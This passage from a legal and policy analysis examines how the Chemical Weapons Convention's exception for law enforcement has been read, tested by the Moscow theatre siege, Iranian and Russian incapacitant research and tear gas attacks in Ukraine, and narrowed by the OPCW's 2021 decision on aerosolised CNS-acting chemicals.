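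Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, made the same point at a May 1992 hearing, published as the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Chemical Weapons Ban Negotiation Issues* (1992). The chairman asked him why incapacitating people was not better than killing them. Meselson replied that soldiers will not put aside their lethal weapons, so in practice armies had used non-lethal chemicals to make their other weapons more effective. He quoted a 1973 report on CS in Vietnam, which found that the hope of using it to prevent civilian casualties in populated areas had not come true. He also thought that the few lives such chemicals might save mattered less than the risk of weakening the general taboo on chemical warfare.

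Michael Krepon, president of the Stimson Center, a security think tank, disagreed. He argued that the Senate and the president had already accepted in 1975 that some military uses of tear gas were justified, and that using it in Vietnam had not led to the use of lethal gas. He wanted to keep the exceptions for prisoner riots and rescues, narrow the one for attacks screened by civilians, and perhaps drop the one for convoys. He also wanted states to report each use to the Executive Council. The treaty contains no such list of exceptions, although one would have answered several questions that lawyers later argued about.

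In the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992), the chairman of the negotiations called riot control agents "a real problem", because armies might develop them into a new generation of chemical weapons that nobody could clearly distinguish from the old ones. Delegations came close to consensus only in the last week of negotiations. They added a definition of riot control agents and Article I(5), which bans their use as a method of warfare.

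According to Meselson and Perry Robinson, the chairman's original text used "domestic" twice, permitting "domestic law enforcement and domestic riot control". The Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992), dated 22 June, already had the final wording, with "domestic" attached only to riot control.

Meselson and Perry Robinson explained the change as a bargain. A minority of states wanted to protect uses of disabling chemicals that went beyond ordinary policing, while others wanted to rule out any use like that in Vietnam. A state they did not name needed to protect its use of toxic chemicals to execute prisoners. Negotiators had an August deadline and no time to find better wording. Kastan describes the vagueness as a deliberate way to win wide acceptance, particularly from the United States. Both accounts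 could be true, in which case the negotiating history cannot settle what the phrase means, because the states never agreed on a meaning.

### The duty to declare

Negotiators also argued about how much states should reveal. Some resisted any duty to declare riot control agents, while others wanted declarations to include toxicity data and the types of munitions and devices. The compromise in Article III(1)(e) requires each state to declare the chemical name, structural formula and registry number of each chemical it holds "for riot control purposes", and to update this within 30 days of any change. States do not have to declare quantities, locations or delivery devices.

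A state must tell the OPCW if its police have CS, but it has no such duty for chemicals that it holds for other kinds of law enforcement. It can keep a fentanyl derivative for hostage rescues without revealing that the stock exists, so the more dangerous chemical gets less scrutiny. In December 1992, a member of parliament asked what the draft treaty meant for Britain's stock of CR, a powerful tear gas. Hansard's *CR gas* records that the minister listed a definition, a rule on use, a permitted purpose and a duty to declare. For an incapacitating chemical, the minister could have listed only the permitted purpose and the treaty's general rules.

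Chayes, Meselson and Smith expected this secrecy to cause trouble even if every government behaved well. States that cannot check each other's claims about law enforcement will tend to assume the worst, and may start their own programmes in response.

The drafters required declarations for tear gas but not for stronger law enforcement chemicals. This omission is weak evidence that they thought the stronger chemicals were unlawful, because the 2002 *Bulletin* editorial *“Law Enforcement” and the CWC* attributes it to lack of time.

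### The case for allowing only riot control agents

Chayes, Meselson and Smith based the restrictive reading on the words "types and quantities". In their view, a chemical is of a type consistent with law enforcement only if it meets the treaty's definition of a riot control agent.

They argued mainly from the treaty's purpose, saying that the general purpose criterion would restrain governments very little if each could decide for itself what law enforcement requires. They also relied on human rights law, which forbids governments to punish people without a fair trial, and argued that police should not inflict lasting chemical harm on people no court has convicted.

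The difficulty is capital punishment, because the drugs used in executions are not riot control agents. Chayes and his co-authors allowed states to use any chemical outside Schedule 1 to carry out a court's sentence on an individual, so they conceded that "law enforcement" covers at least some other chemicals. A supporter can answer that an executioner controls the dose and gives it to one person, so a drug that suits an execution may still be the wrong type for a crowd. That answer is reasonable, but it relies on the circumstances of use, and the treaty does not explicitly make the definition of a riot control agent the test.

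This reading is also less strict than it sounds. The definition covers "disabling physical effects" as well as irritation, and Chayes and his co-authors accepted that a paralysing chemical could qualify if its effects were brief. Fidler mentioned the worry that governments would relabel new incapacitating chemicals as riot control agents.

### The case for allowing anything outside Schedule 1

Fidler gave four reasons why the treaty does not limit the police to riot control agents:

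1. The law enforcement provision allows capital punishment, which uses other chemicals.
2. Article II(1)(a) applies the permitted purposes to "toxic chemicals" in general and does not mention riot control agents.
3. The annex bars Schedule 1 chemicals from law enforcement but has no similar rule for Schedules 2 and 3. A riot control agent cannot be on any schedule, so the treaty must leave some other chemicals available.
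4. Russia used such a chemical in Moscow, and the other parties acquiesced.

The second and third reasons are the strongest, because they rely on the text and explain why the drafters singled out Schedule 1. They do not settle which chemicals pass the test of types and quantities. The first reason shows that the phrase covers more than tear gas, but we can infer little about gas in a theatre from an injection in a prison.

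The fourth is weak. The law of treaties gives weight to later practice when it shows that the parties agree on an interpretation, and silence after a terrorist attack may show only that governments did not want to criticise Russia. Fidler himself accepted that one incident could not settle the matter. States have also said little about law enforcement in general. An article from the Indian defence institute IDSA (2018) noted that CWC parties had not publicly raised at the OPCW even the misuse of tear gas by police, and that none of the OPCW's policymaking bodies had addressed what "law enforcement" covers.

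Kastan also reads the treaty as exempting "other law enforcement related toxic chemicals" along with riot control agents. More broadly, he objects that bans on particular weapons can rule out a more humane option. He prefers rules about how soldiers fight, such as the duty to keep civilian harm proportionate. But he did not want the United States to leave the CWC, because history suggests that non-lethal chemicals might not make war any more humane.

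### How human rights and drug laws narrow the choice

A reading of the Convention that allows the wider range of chemicals can still restrict their use. Fidler interpreted "types and quantities" in light of human rights law and arrived at two tests. If police cannot control the dose or the conditions of exposure, they may use an incapacitating chemical only in an extreme emergency, when lives are at stake and less dangerous methods have failed. They must also prepare medical care for everyone exposed. Police can control the dose only when they already have the person in custody, where drugging someone without consent or a medical reason is normally degrading treatment. Fidler left a narrow exception for detainees who pose an immediate violent threat to themselves or others.

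The ICRC's 2012 *Toxic Chemicals as Weapons for Law Enforcement* goes further by treating these chemicals as potentially lethal force, which police may use only as a last resort to protect life. In a hostage rescue, the gas reaches both captors and hostages, so police also need to justify the harm it is certain to do to the hostages.

The ICRC added an argument from drug control law. Two UN treaties, from 1961 and 1971, limit the possession and use of listed drugs to "medical and scientific purposes", and the lists include fentanyl, many of its derivatives and many sedatives. Knocking out hostage-takers serves neither purpose. This argument does not depend on how the CWC is read, but it covers only listed drugs, so it might not cover a newly invented compound for a while. The ICRC concluded that the law as a whole leaves "little room, if any" for chemicals other than riot control agents.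 It also noted that a state could adopt this limit on its own, as Germany had already done in its national law.

The ICRC argued that the law left almost no room for using incapacitating chemicals as weapons, but it also warned that legal ambiguity could lead back to chemical warfare. In *Incapacitating Chemicals and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2012), a post on the blog Arms Control Law, Fidler objected that these claims were inconsistent. He argued that if several bodies of law already forbid the weapons, a return to chemical warfare would require open violations, so calling it a slippery slope is misleading. He added that states could use either claim as an excuse to do nothing.

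The objection exposes a real tension, but the two claims are compatible if "ambiguity" means disagreement between governments. A lawyer may think one reading is clearly correct while several governments act on another, and governments decide what to stockpile.

### The Moscow siege under each reading

If riot control agents are the only toxic chemicals allowed for law enforcement, the gas in the theatre was a chemical weapon, regardless of how many hostages were saved. It was not an irritant, and many victims needed urgent treatment to survive. Russia's stock of it would also have been illegal before the siege began, and Russia should have declared and destroyed it.

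If any chemical outside Schedule 1 is potentially lawful, Russia's use of a fentanyl derivative was probably lawful, because freeing hostages is law enforcement and fentanyl derivatives are not on Schedule 1. The remaining question is whether a chemical that killed more than a tenth of the hostages was of a type and quantity consistent with rescuing them. A defender would say it was, given the explosives in the hall. According to Fidler, most experts thought the operation fell within the law enforcement provision. On this reading, Russia could also have kept its stock secret until the day it used it.

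Human rights law focuses instead on the decision to use the gas and on the rescue. Fidler considered the Moscow theatre siege an extreme situation in which using the gas could be legitimate, provided the authorities took every precaution for the hostages. The European Court of Human Rights later reasoned similarly.

The ICRC doubted the part of the judgment that accepted the use of the gas, because the Court did not know exactly which chemical Russia had used and so could not properly judge whether the deaths were foreseeable. The ICRC also thought that adequate immediate care was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" in such a situation. On Fidler's view, better preparation could have made the operation lawful, but if the ICRC is right about the medical care, it is hard to see what preparation would have been enough.

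### When law enforcement becomes warfare

Under all these readings, law enforcement cannot include a method of warfare. Otherwise, a government fighting a civil war could gas rebels and say it was enforcing its criminal code. But the CWC does not define "method of warfare" either.

Chayes, Meselson and Smith proposed defining "method of warfare" to cover any use of toxic effects against enemy combatants, whatever the motive, and any use against other people that is meant to advance a specific military objective in war. They allowed no exceptions for use against combatants because almost any such use serves a military aim, and because they did not want to encourage self-serving claims about saving lives.

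Kastan noted that many treaties on the law of war refer to "methods or means", where means are weapons and methods are ways of using them. The CWC refers only to a "method of warfare", which may suggest that some uses of tear gas in a war zone are lawful. The negotiating chairman recorded a common view that any method of warfare dependent on toxic properties should be banned, but neither his note nor the CWC defines "method of warfare".

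The four uses in Ford's order show where two of these interpretations agree and where they part. All four concern riot control agents.

| Use in Executive Order 11850 | Chayes, Meselson and Smith | Fidler |
|---|---|---|
| Riots under military control | Generally lawful | Lawful |
| Civilians screening an attack | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Rescues in remote areas | Sometimes lawful, but never against enemy combatants | Unlawful |
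| Convoys behind the front | Lawful unless the attackers are combatants in a war | Lawful against civil disturbances |

**A prison riot in occupied territory** is the easiest case. An occupying army has a legal duty to keep order, and prisoners of war are no longer fighting. Fidler cited the ICRC's commentary on the Geneva Conventions, which suggests that guards try tear gas or truncheons before weapons of war. Chayes and his co-authors also accepted tear gas here, because putting down a riot has at most a remote connection to winning the war. The legality of using a stronger chemical is more doubtful. Fidler's reasoning might allow it in an extreme emergency, but he noted that no state had ever claimed that right for its military abroad.

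**Counter-insurgency** is harder, because an insurgency can grow from crime into war. Fidler took his threshold from a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Once an organised group controls enough territory to carry out sustained military operations, fighting it is armed conflict, and even tear gas becomes a prohibited method of warfare. The test works badly for groups that hold no territory, such as a network of bombers. Governments also have an obvious interest in calling their opponents criminals.

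Peacekeepers often do police work in someone else's country. After mobs attacked monasteries in Kosovo in March 2004 and German troops could not stop them, Germany announced that it would equip its peacekeepers with riot control agents. Fidler considered such use lawful if the host state consents or the UN Security Council has authorised the mission. Kastan reached a similar conclusion about a hypothetical riot in Kabul in which the Afghan government asks American troops for help. He found nothing in the convention's text that limits law enforcement to a state's own territory. This would have been much harder to argue under the original wording, "domestic law enforcement".

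The main disagreement is about using tear gas on combatants. When the U.S. Senate approved the CWC in 1997, it declared that American peacekeepers could use riot control agents against combatants, and it barred the president from changing Ford's order. Fidler rejected the claim about combatants because the policing that international law allows soldiers to do involves civilians and prisoners. Britain's defence secretary, by contrast, said in 2003 that British forces would not use non-lethal chemical weapons in any military operation.

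Hostage rescue during an armed conflict is the hardest case for the distinction. Kastan considered a case based on the 2003 invasion of Iraq, in which fighters in Basra surround themselves with civilians who cannot leave. The general law of war would favour tear gas over artillery, since it would endanger far fewer civilians. Yet he concluded that the CWC would probably forbid tear gas here, even under the US interpretation of the treaty. This is the best example of how the ban can harm civilians, although it assumes that troops would not follow the gas with gunfire, which they did in Vietnam.

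The Moscow siege could also have counted as part of a war. Military forces took part in the raid, and Russia's Constitutional Court had described the fighting in Chechnya as an armed conflict. If the hostage-takers were combatants in that conflict, the rule proposed by Chayes and his co-authors would have forbidden even tear gas. Most lawyers instead saw the raid as law enforcement, because it responded to a crime in a city far from the front. Kastan expected much less agreement if the same raid had taken place in Chechnya. The ICRC warned that a party to a conflict may deny that any armed conflict exists. The government that wants to use the gas would then also decide whether it is at war.

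## What states developed and used under the exception

States must declare their tear gas to the OPCW but not the stronger chemicals they hold for police use, so little is publicly known about incapacitant programmes. Crowley and Dando, two researchers at the University of Bradford, compiled much of what is known from sales brochures, scientific papers and letters to governments. They concluded that China, Israel and Russia had acquired or developed incapacitating weapons, and that security services in those countries had held or used them since the CWC took effect in 1997. In several other countries, they found only research that could be used for either medicine or weapons.

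The U.S. State Department is the other main source. It reports to Congress every year on which states comply with the treaty, using intelligence that outsiders cannot check. Most of the countries it accuses are rivals of the United States. Another member state could test an accusation by requesting a challenge inspection of the suspected site. No state has ever done so, largely for fear of a refusal or a retaliatory request, according to FDD's *Countering Iran's Covert Chemical Weapons Program* (2026), a memo from a Washington think tank that favours more pressure on Iran.

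### Russia and China

Russia used an incapacitant in the Moscow theatre siege, as its health minister acknowledged. What Russia did afterwards is less clear. Crowley and Dando cite a 2005 conference paper in which Russian scientists modelled the release of a "calmative" in a building full of hostages. Two of those scientists reported in London in 2009 on the first phase of a project called "Gas Flow". Other Russian researchers published work on how drugs bind to opioid receptors.

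The modelling is good evidence that Russian scientists were still interested in using gas for hostage rescues. It is consistent with a law enforcement purpose, and better modelling might prevent some deaths of the kind that occurred in Moscow. The receptor studies are much weaker evidence of that interest, since a laboratory looking for a new painkiller could have published them.

The U.S. State Department's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2022) expresses concern that Russia is pursuing such drugs for offensive purposes. The public evidence it cites is the siege itself, Russia's opposition to restrictions, and a 2018 Russian paper arguing that the convention does not regulate the use of these chemicals as aerosols for law enforcement. This shows that Russia wants to keep the option, but not that it has built a military weapon. Russia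 has defended its legal right to use such chemicals but has not disclosed what it holds.

The evidence for China includes advertising brochures. Crowley and Dando cite one from NORINCO, a Chinese arms manufacturer, distributed at a security exhibition in Paris in 1995, and others from a company called State 9619 Plant, distributed at police equipment shows in Beijing in 2004 and 2006. *Perilous Paths* (Crowley, 2016) describes the Chinese weapons as targeting individuals. They therefore avoid some of the problems of filling a theatre with gas, but a police officer still cannot examine the target or adjust the dose as an anaesthetist would.

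The US State Department said that scientists at a Chinese military institute had expressed interest in military applications of "pharmaceutical-based agents", its term for weapons made from drugs such as anaesthetics, and were making and testing candidates. It said it could not certify China's compliance, which is weaker than its finding that Russia and Iran were non-compliant. The Washington Times (2025) quoted an American official repeating the concern about China. In 2021, China joined Iran, Russia and Syria in a statement that the convention lets states "choose their own method of law enforcement" within its limits on types and quantities. That statement answers the legal question but does not explain the military scientists' work.

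### Iran

Iran's programme is the best documented after Russia's, although much of the documentation comes from its enemies. According to the State Department, two universities under military control have since 2005 researched chemicals that sedate people, detach them from their surroundings or impair memory. Some of the published papers mentioned the chemicals' possible use as weapons, and one cited the fentanyl used in Moscow.

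In 2014 the chemistry department of Iran's Imam Hossein University tried to buy kilograms of medetomidine, a sedative, from Chinese exporters. The US State Department said this was more than 10,000 effective doses and noted that the chemistry department had little history of medical or veterinary research. By this argument, the attempted purchase failed the treaty's test of types and quantities because the amount was too large for the research the university gave as its purpose. The argument does not show whether the real purpose was policing or war.

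In 2023, according to the FDD memo, hackers published documents from the university that described tests of drugs in grenades. The American ambassador to the OPCW said in March 2024 that the documents explained how to turn medetomidine into a weapon. In July 2025 an Israeli diplomat told a special OPCW meeting that Iran appeared to have produced fentanyl-based munitions, and that Israel had bombed the research site responsible the month before. Several groups and individuals have also alleged that Iran used poisonous chemicals on protesters in January 2026.

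Iran denies breaking the treaty. Israel had an interest in justifying its attack, and the bombing destroyed a site inspectors could have visited. FDD itself cites the intelligence failures before the 2003 invasion of Iraq as a reason for caution. The documents and the attempted purchase make a weapons programme plausible, but the claim that Iran has finished munitions depends mainly on Israel's word.

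The firmest finding against Iran concerns the tear gas CR. Iran's defence ministry advertised a personal spray containing CR, and the defence company Shahid Meisami Group promoted a CR hand grenade at arms fairs. The State Department says that Iran has marketed CR products for export since 2012 but has never declared that it holds CR for riot control. The charge that Iran failed to declare CR is easier to check than the charge that it made fentanyl grenades, because the OPCW can compare the advertisements with Iran's confidential declaration.

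### Israel, the United States and the Czech Republic

In the main Israeli case, Israeli agents in Jordan tried to kill a Hamas leader, Khaled Mashal, in September 1997 with a poison that press reports linked to fentanyl. Israel supplied an antidote after Jordan demanded one, so its involvement is not in serious doubt. Crowley and Dando include the attack in their survey of incapacitating weapons. But an assassination attempt in another country is not law enforcement under any of the usual readings, and Israel has signed the CWC without ratifying it. The case shows that such a chemical can kill a chosen person, but it provides little evidence about what the treaty's exception encouraged.

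The United States had the longest history of research in this field, and Crowley lists it among the countries that did potentially relevant work after 1997. In 2006, the Air Force's university press published a paper on the "offensive use of chemical technologies" by special forces. This shows that the idea was publicly discussed, but not that the military adopted it. By 2016, Crowley reported, the United States and Britain had formally declared that they neither possessed incapacitating chemical weapons nor were developing them. Outsiders cannot verify such a declaration, but a government that made one would be embarrassed if anyone exposed a secret programme.

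Czech researchers were unusually open about possible uses. In 2005 they presented papers titled "Pharmacological Non-Lethal Weapons" and "Ultrapotent Opioids as Non-Lethal Weapons", the second at a NATO meeting. Two years later they reported on drugs that made macaques less aggressive. Members of the same group then published in journals of primatology and veterinary anaesthesia on how to immobilise monkeys and apes. These later studies could help a zoo vet or a weapons designer, and no one can tell from the experiments alone which the researchers had in mind.

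The Czech authority responsible for the CWC answered questions from Bradford in 2014. Crowley and Dando did not list the Czech Republic among the countries that had acquired or developed such weapons, and Crowley's later article describes the Czech work only as potentially applicable to them. India, whose researchers studied the effects of inhaled fentanyl on mice, is in a similar position.

### Tear gas shells that fly for miles

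States agree that police may use riot control agents, but there is a dispute over whether police may use incapacitants at all. The doubts about riot control agents are about how police deliver them. Crowley's article lists products that manufacturers designed to carry tear gas much further, or in much larger amounts, than an ordinary hand grenade or police launcher.

| Device | Origin | Weight or rate of fire | Range |
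|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle-mounted 38 mm launcher | China | 200 grenades a minute | At least 300 m |
| 82 mm mortar shell | Russia | 3.5 kg | More than 2.6 km |
| 120 mm mortar or artillery munition | Russia | 16 kg | Up to 6.8 km |
| 120 mm mortar round | Turkey | 17.34 kg | 8.1 km |
| Cluster bomb | Russia | 500 kg | Dropped from the air |

Range matters because police use tear gas to make people leave. To do that, officers have to see the crowd, warn it, keep an exit open and stop firing once people move. A mortar crew eight kilometres away cannot do any of this on its own. A 17-kilogram shell can also kill anyone it hits, whatever it contains.

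A larger payload makes a bigger cloud, which people take longer to escape. Crowley warned that mortar and artillery shells sold for riot control could also disperse classic chemical warfare agents. Inspectors can rarely observe a government's purpose directly, but they can easily measure range and payload. Those measurements are good evidence of purpose when a device would make sense on a battlefield and almost nowhere else.

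No exact threshold separates permitted devices from banned ones. One American launcher, the IronFist, can reportedly fire more than 250 small tear gas grenades into a crowd within two minutes. Crowley accepted that police might be justified in using some wide-area devices at a very large disturbance, if they respected human rights standards and the treaty's limit on quantities, but he thought that artillery shells, aerial bombs, cluster munitions and large mortar shells had no legitimate police use. The OPCW's scientific advisers raised concerns about long-range munitions in 2012, but when Crowley wrote in 2016, the organisation had no procedure for deciding which devices broke the rules.

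In 2010 researchers found Turkey's state-owned arms manufacturer promoting the 120 mm tear gas mortar round at an exhibition in Cape Town. The Turkish ambassador to the OPCW confirmed in February 2011 that the convention prohibited this round and other mortar ammunition containing tear gas. Turkey then reported that it had destroyed all the remaining rounds. The general purpose criterion worked here without an inspection or a vote because outsiders found the evidence and the government accepted the rule.

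Public information about the Russian munitions dates from 2009 or earlier, and Crowley did not know whether production continued or any stocks remained.

Drones make range a less reliable test of whether a weapon is suited to policing. By 2015 a South African company was offering a drone that could spray a crowd with pepper balls, and had announced another that could carry 48 tear gas grenades. A drone with a camera lets its operator see people several kilometres away, so distance no longer proves that the user cannot aim or watch the result. Drones also let an army use grenades small enough for policing.

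### Tear gas on the front line in Ukraine

On 20 September 2024 a small commercial drone dropped a gas grenade on a Ukrainian border guard post near the village of Illinka, according to a Ukrainian investigation described in Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (2026). OPCW (2024) reported that two laboratories had independently found the tear gas CS in a grenade from the trench and in the soil beside it. A second request for assistance, described by OPCW (2025), covered three more incidents in October 2024 near Illinka and the neighbouring village of Mariivka, and tests again found CS. Laboratories have examined samples from five incidents, including the February 2025 attack near Mariivka.

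Ukraine's own count is far higher. In autumn 2025 it told the OPCW's Executive Council that it had documented almost 11,000 uses of munitions containing hazardous chemicals, and that 2,862 service members had sought medical care for symptoms. *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents* (Fenbert, 2026) reports that the count had reached 14,000 by November 2026. These figures were compiled by a country at war, and outside experts have tested samples from only a handful of the incidents. The five incidents also come from one small area, so they confirm that attacks happened without showing how many there were along the whole front.

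The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* reports that the OPCW's mandate was "never to look at where the grenades came from". Ukraine therefore investigated the September attack itself, with technical help from the OPCW, and published the result on 17 November 2026. It blamed Russian forces, based partly on footage from a pro-Russian Telegram channel. The OPCW found that Ukraine's procedures for collecting and keeping evidence met its standards, but that finding does not endorse Ukraine's conclusion. Two days later Ukrainian prosecutors named a Russian colonel, Petr Popov, as a suspect. They allege that troops acting on his orders dropped at least seven CS grenades between September 2024 and January 2025, but no court has tried him.

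Russia denies using banned chemical munitions. Its envoy to the OPCW said the 79-page Ukrainian report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel (Vivdych 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*). But some of the evidence against Russia comes from Russian sources. At the OPCW, the UK cited a video, presented by a reporter for the Russian state broadcaster Russia Today, that showed Russian forces dropping a gas grenade on Ukrainian troops (UK 2024). A British defence minister later said Russia had publicly admitted using riot control agents on the battlefield (UK Defence Journal, *UK addresses Russian use of chemical weapons in Ukraine*).

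Russia also accuses Ukraine of using chloropicrin, a choking agent. In July 2026 its envoy said that Ukrainian forces had used munitions filled with it on 6 January and 17 April, Алешин (2026) reported in *Россия ждет реакции ОЗХО на нарушения Украиной конвенции о запрещении химоружия* on the Russian state news site Vesti. The envoy also accused them of mining and blowing up tanks of ammonia and acids. These claims rest on his account of material that Russia gave to the OPCW. Ukraine (2025) said that its forces do not use gas grenades or any other riot control agent against Russian troops.

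Western governments also accuse Russia of using chloropicrin. The United States determined in May 2024 that Russian forces had used it (Rozei, 2024, *U.S. Accuses Russia of Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*). In July 2025, Dutch military intelligence said it had confirmed this and warned that the chemical can kill at high concentrations in enclosed spaces, which include dugouts (IDSA, 2025, *Chemical and Biological News*).

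Chloropicrin is on one of the treaty's control lists, so it cannot count as a riot control agent. The OPCW's reports from Ukraine identify CS but do not confirm chloropicrin. The FDD memo wrongly says that laboratories confirmed choking chemicals there. Two governments' intelligence findings make the accusation of chloropicrin use credible, but neither government has published enough evidence for others to check it.

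Dropping CS tear gas on enemy positions to force troops out of shelter uses it as a method of warfare, which breaches Article I(5) of the Chemical Weapons Convention whichever army does it. The exception for law enforcement does not cover this use.

### Whether lawful stocks made the breach easier

A state may make CS tear gas grenades, store them and train people to use them without saying how many it has. An inspector who found a warehouse full of them in Russia would not necessarily have found a violation. Inspectors have a chance to discover a nerve agent violation before anyone uses the agent, because the stock itself is illegal, but the clearest violation involving tear gas may be visible only after soldiers use it in combat.

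The supply argument is therefore fairly strong. Russia did not need a secret factory to obtain CS, and it had a lawful reason to keep the chemical after it destroyed its declared chemical weapons in 2017. This does not show that the grenades came from police stores. Ukrainian investigators traced how the grenades were made and supplied, according to h.ua's *Підозра полковнику РФ через застосування хімічної зброї на Дніпропетровщині* (2026). If they came from a police depot, Russia got the weapon directly through the police exception, but if a factory made them for the army, the exception may have provided little more than a lawful industry and a familiar product.

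It is harder to show that the exception influenced the decision to use gas. The State Department accuses Russia of keeping an undeclared chemical weapons programme and of using Novichok nerve agents in two assassination attempts, in 2018 and 2020. Russia denies both attacks, but if the accusations are true, Russia was willing to break the treaty even when the police exception could not justify its actions. The alleged use of chloropicrin would be further evidence of this. A total ban on CS might have made the gas attacks rarer and more expensive, but it probably would not have stopped a government that was prepared to ignore it.

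States' earlier silence may also have mattered. Crowley wrote in 2016 that no state at the OPCW had publicly challenged the alleged use of riot control agents by American troops to clear caves in Afghanistan or by Turkish forces against Kurdish fighters. He worried that the practice might spread and gain acceptance. Governments have objected to the attacks in Ukraine, however. In November 2026, 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop them and asked for the perpetrators to be identified. That response suggests the rule still has support, though it has not stopped the attacks.

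### Erosion, violation or unproven

The Moscow siege is the strongest candidate for erosion of the ban. Russia could present the operation as law enforcement, and Iranian researchers later cited it in work on similar chemicals. They might have done that work anyway, so the evidence for erosion is good but not conclusive.

The exception arguably covers the Chinese police weapons too, but there is no clear sign that other states copied them or relaxed their own rules. Some of the cases listed as unproven are violations if the accusations are true. The Israeli attack in Jordan is not in the table because it did not depend on the exception.

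| Conduct | Best evidence | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Russia's gas in the Moscow theatre | Official admission and laboratory tests | Probable erosion |
| Iran's published research on sedatives | Papers that mention weapons and cite Moscow | Probable erosion |
| CS on the front line in Ukraine | Laboratory tests and an investigation blaming Russia | Violation |
| Turkey's 120 mm tear gas round | Turkey's own statement to the OPCW | Violation, since corrected |
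| Iran's failure to declare CR | Iranian advertising and the U.S. State Department | Probable violation |
| Iranian fentanyl munitions | Israeli statements | Unproven |
| Chloropicrin used by Russia | American and Dutch intelligence | Unproven, but credible |
| Chloropicrin used by Ukraine | Statements by Russia's envoy | Unproven |
| Russian long-range tear gas munitions | Product information from 2009 or earlier | Unproven that any remain |
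| Military drug research in China | U.S. State Department | Unproven |
| Chinese incapacitant weapons for police | Sales brochures | Unproven as erosion |
| American and Czech research after 1997 | Published papers | Unproven |

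## The 2021 decision on aerosolised chemicals that act on the nervous system

On 1 December 2021, nineteen years after the Moscow siege, the members of the CWC voted by 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions, that law enforcement does not include spraying people with CNS-acting chemicals. These are chemicals that act mainly on the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord), such as fentanyl. The decision covered the kind of use that had killed hostages in Moscow, but it did not define "law enforcement", and Russia, China and Iran denied that it had any legal effect.

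### Thirteen years of preparation

Switzerland brought the issue to the OPCW in 2008 with a working paper for the Second Review Conference, a meeting where members examine how the treaty is working. Australia became another leading advocate in 2014. The Swiss ambassador told the Executive Council that informal discussions lasted more than a decade before the two countries and the United States began working towards a formal decision (Walker-Nederkoorn, 2021, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Heinz Walker-Nederkoorn*).

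Some of the delay came from confusion about what to call these chemicals. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, an expert panel that advises the director-general, used the terms "non-lethal agents", "incapacitants" and "incapacitating chemicals" at various times, according to the Russian Federation's *Questions and Answers Regarding the Proposal to Prohibit the Aerosolised Use* (2021). In 2011 the Board noted that the CWC did not define "incapacitants". It later settled on "CNS-acting chemicals", which describes how the chemicals work without implying that victims will survive.

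Most of the sponsors' scientific case came from the Board's report of April 2018. The Board found that CNS-acting chemicals do not meet the treaty's definition of a riot control agent, because their effects usually go beyond temporary irritation of the senses. It also found that they "can have a very low safety margin when delivered as an aerosol" (a cloud of fine droplets or particles), because the cloud spreads unevenly, people respond differently to the same dose, and the user needs the chemical to work quickly. The Board considered the technical discussion "exhausted" and saw no value in returning to it.

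Russia pointed out that the Board had never recommended a ban, but the Board's job was to describe the chemicals. Deciding what counts as law enforcement was up to the member states.

Support among those states grew slowly. A joint paper from December 2015 had 23 backers, and the OPCW States Parties' *Aerosolisation of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals for Law Enforcement Purposes* (2017) had 39 by March 2017. In 2000 researchers at Pennsylvania State University had assessed 32 drugs as possible "calmatives", but from 2013 the United States stated officially that it was not developing incapacitating chemicals. This change probably helped, because a government that still wanted such weapons would have been unlikely to become a sponsor.

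### Why the sponsors called a vote

The OPCW traditionally decided by consensus, so opponents could delay a proposal indefinitely. Russia had a reason to oppose this one, because it was the only state known to have used such a chemical on a large crowd.

The sponsors submitted a draft decision to the Council in October 2019. In March 2020 Russia responded with its own plan, and the Council postponed the matter until its next session (Dando, 2020). Under the Russian plan, states would first agree on which chemicals are riot control agents. They would then define terms such as "law enforcement purposes", list the chemicals to be restricted, consult the UN's drug control bodies and finally amend the CWC under Article XV.

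Some of these steps were sensible, but Russia could have blocked the last one, because an amendment under Article XV fails if a single state votes against it. The sponsors therefore presented their text as an interpretation of the existing treaty, so it needed only a two-thirds majority.

By then, voting had also become more common at the OPCW. Pakistan's ambassador dated the change to 2018 (Rathore, 2021, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Shujjat Ali Rathore*). In June that year, members had voted to let the organisation identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Once states had settled such a serious dispute by majority vote, the sponsors had less reason to keep waiting for Russia.

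The Council took up the draft on 11 March 2021. Russia moved to postpone it until the next session and lost.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's motion to postpone, Council, March 2021 | 5 | 27 | 9 |
| The draft decision, Council, March 2021 | 28 | 3 | 10 |
| The final decision, Conference, December 2021 | 85 | 10 | 33 |

The Council adopted the draft decision with no votes to spare, since a decision needs two thirds of all 41 members, which is 28. The voting lists in the OPCW's *Report of the Ninety-Sixth Session of the Executive Council* (2021) show that the 27 states that opposed the motion to postpone all supported the draft. The 28th vote came from Senegal, which had abstained on that motion. The Philippines abstained on the draft, although it had co-sponsored it.

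At the Conference in November, Switzerland again asked for a vote. Walker-Nederkoorn (2021) said he regretted that consensus seemed impossible, but thought a vote was justified after so many years of discussion. Such a request starts a 24-hour delay, during which the chairperson looks for a compromise, according to *OPCW*, Quinn's (2021) summary for a coalition of non-governmental groups. The delay produced no compromise.

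The Conference counts only votes for and against, so the 85 states in favour had 89% of the vote, but they were fewer than half of the OPCW's 193 members. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Sixth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2021), Belarus, Bolivia, Cambodia, China, Iran, Laos, Nicaragua, Russia, Tajikistan and Zimbabwe voted against. India, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa abstained, as did three of Russia's military allies, Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Syria opposed the decision but had lost its voting rights that April.

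### The decision, paragraph by paragraph

The decision (C-26/DEC.10) has a long preamble and five numbered paragraphs. In the preamble, the Conference repeats the general purpose criterion and the Scientific Advisory Board's findings. It also cites its power under Article VIII to decide on any question about the CWC that the Council brings to it.

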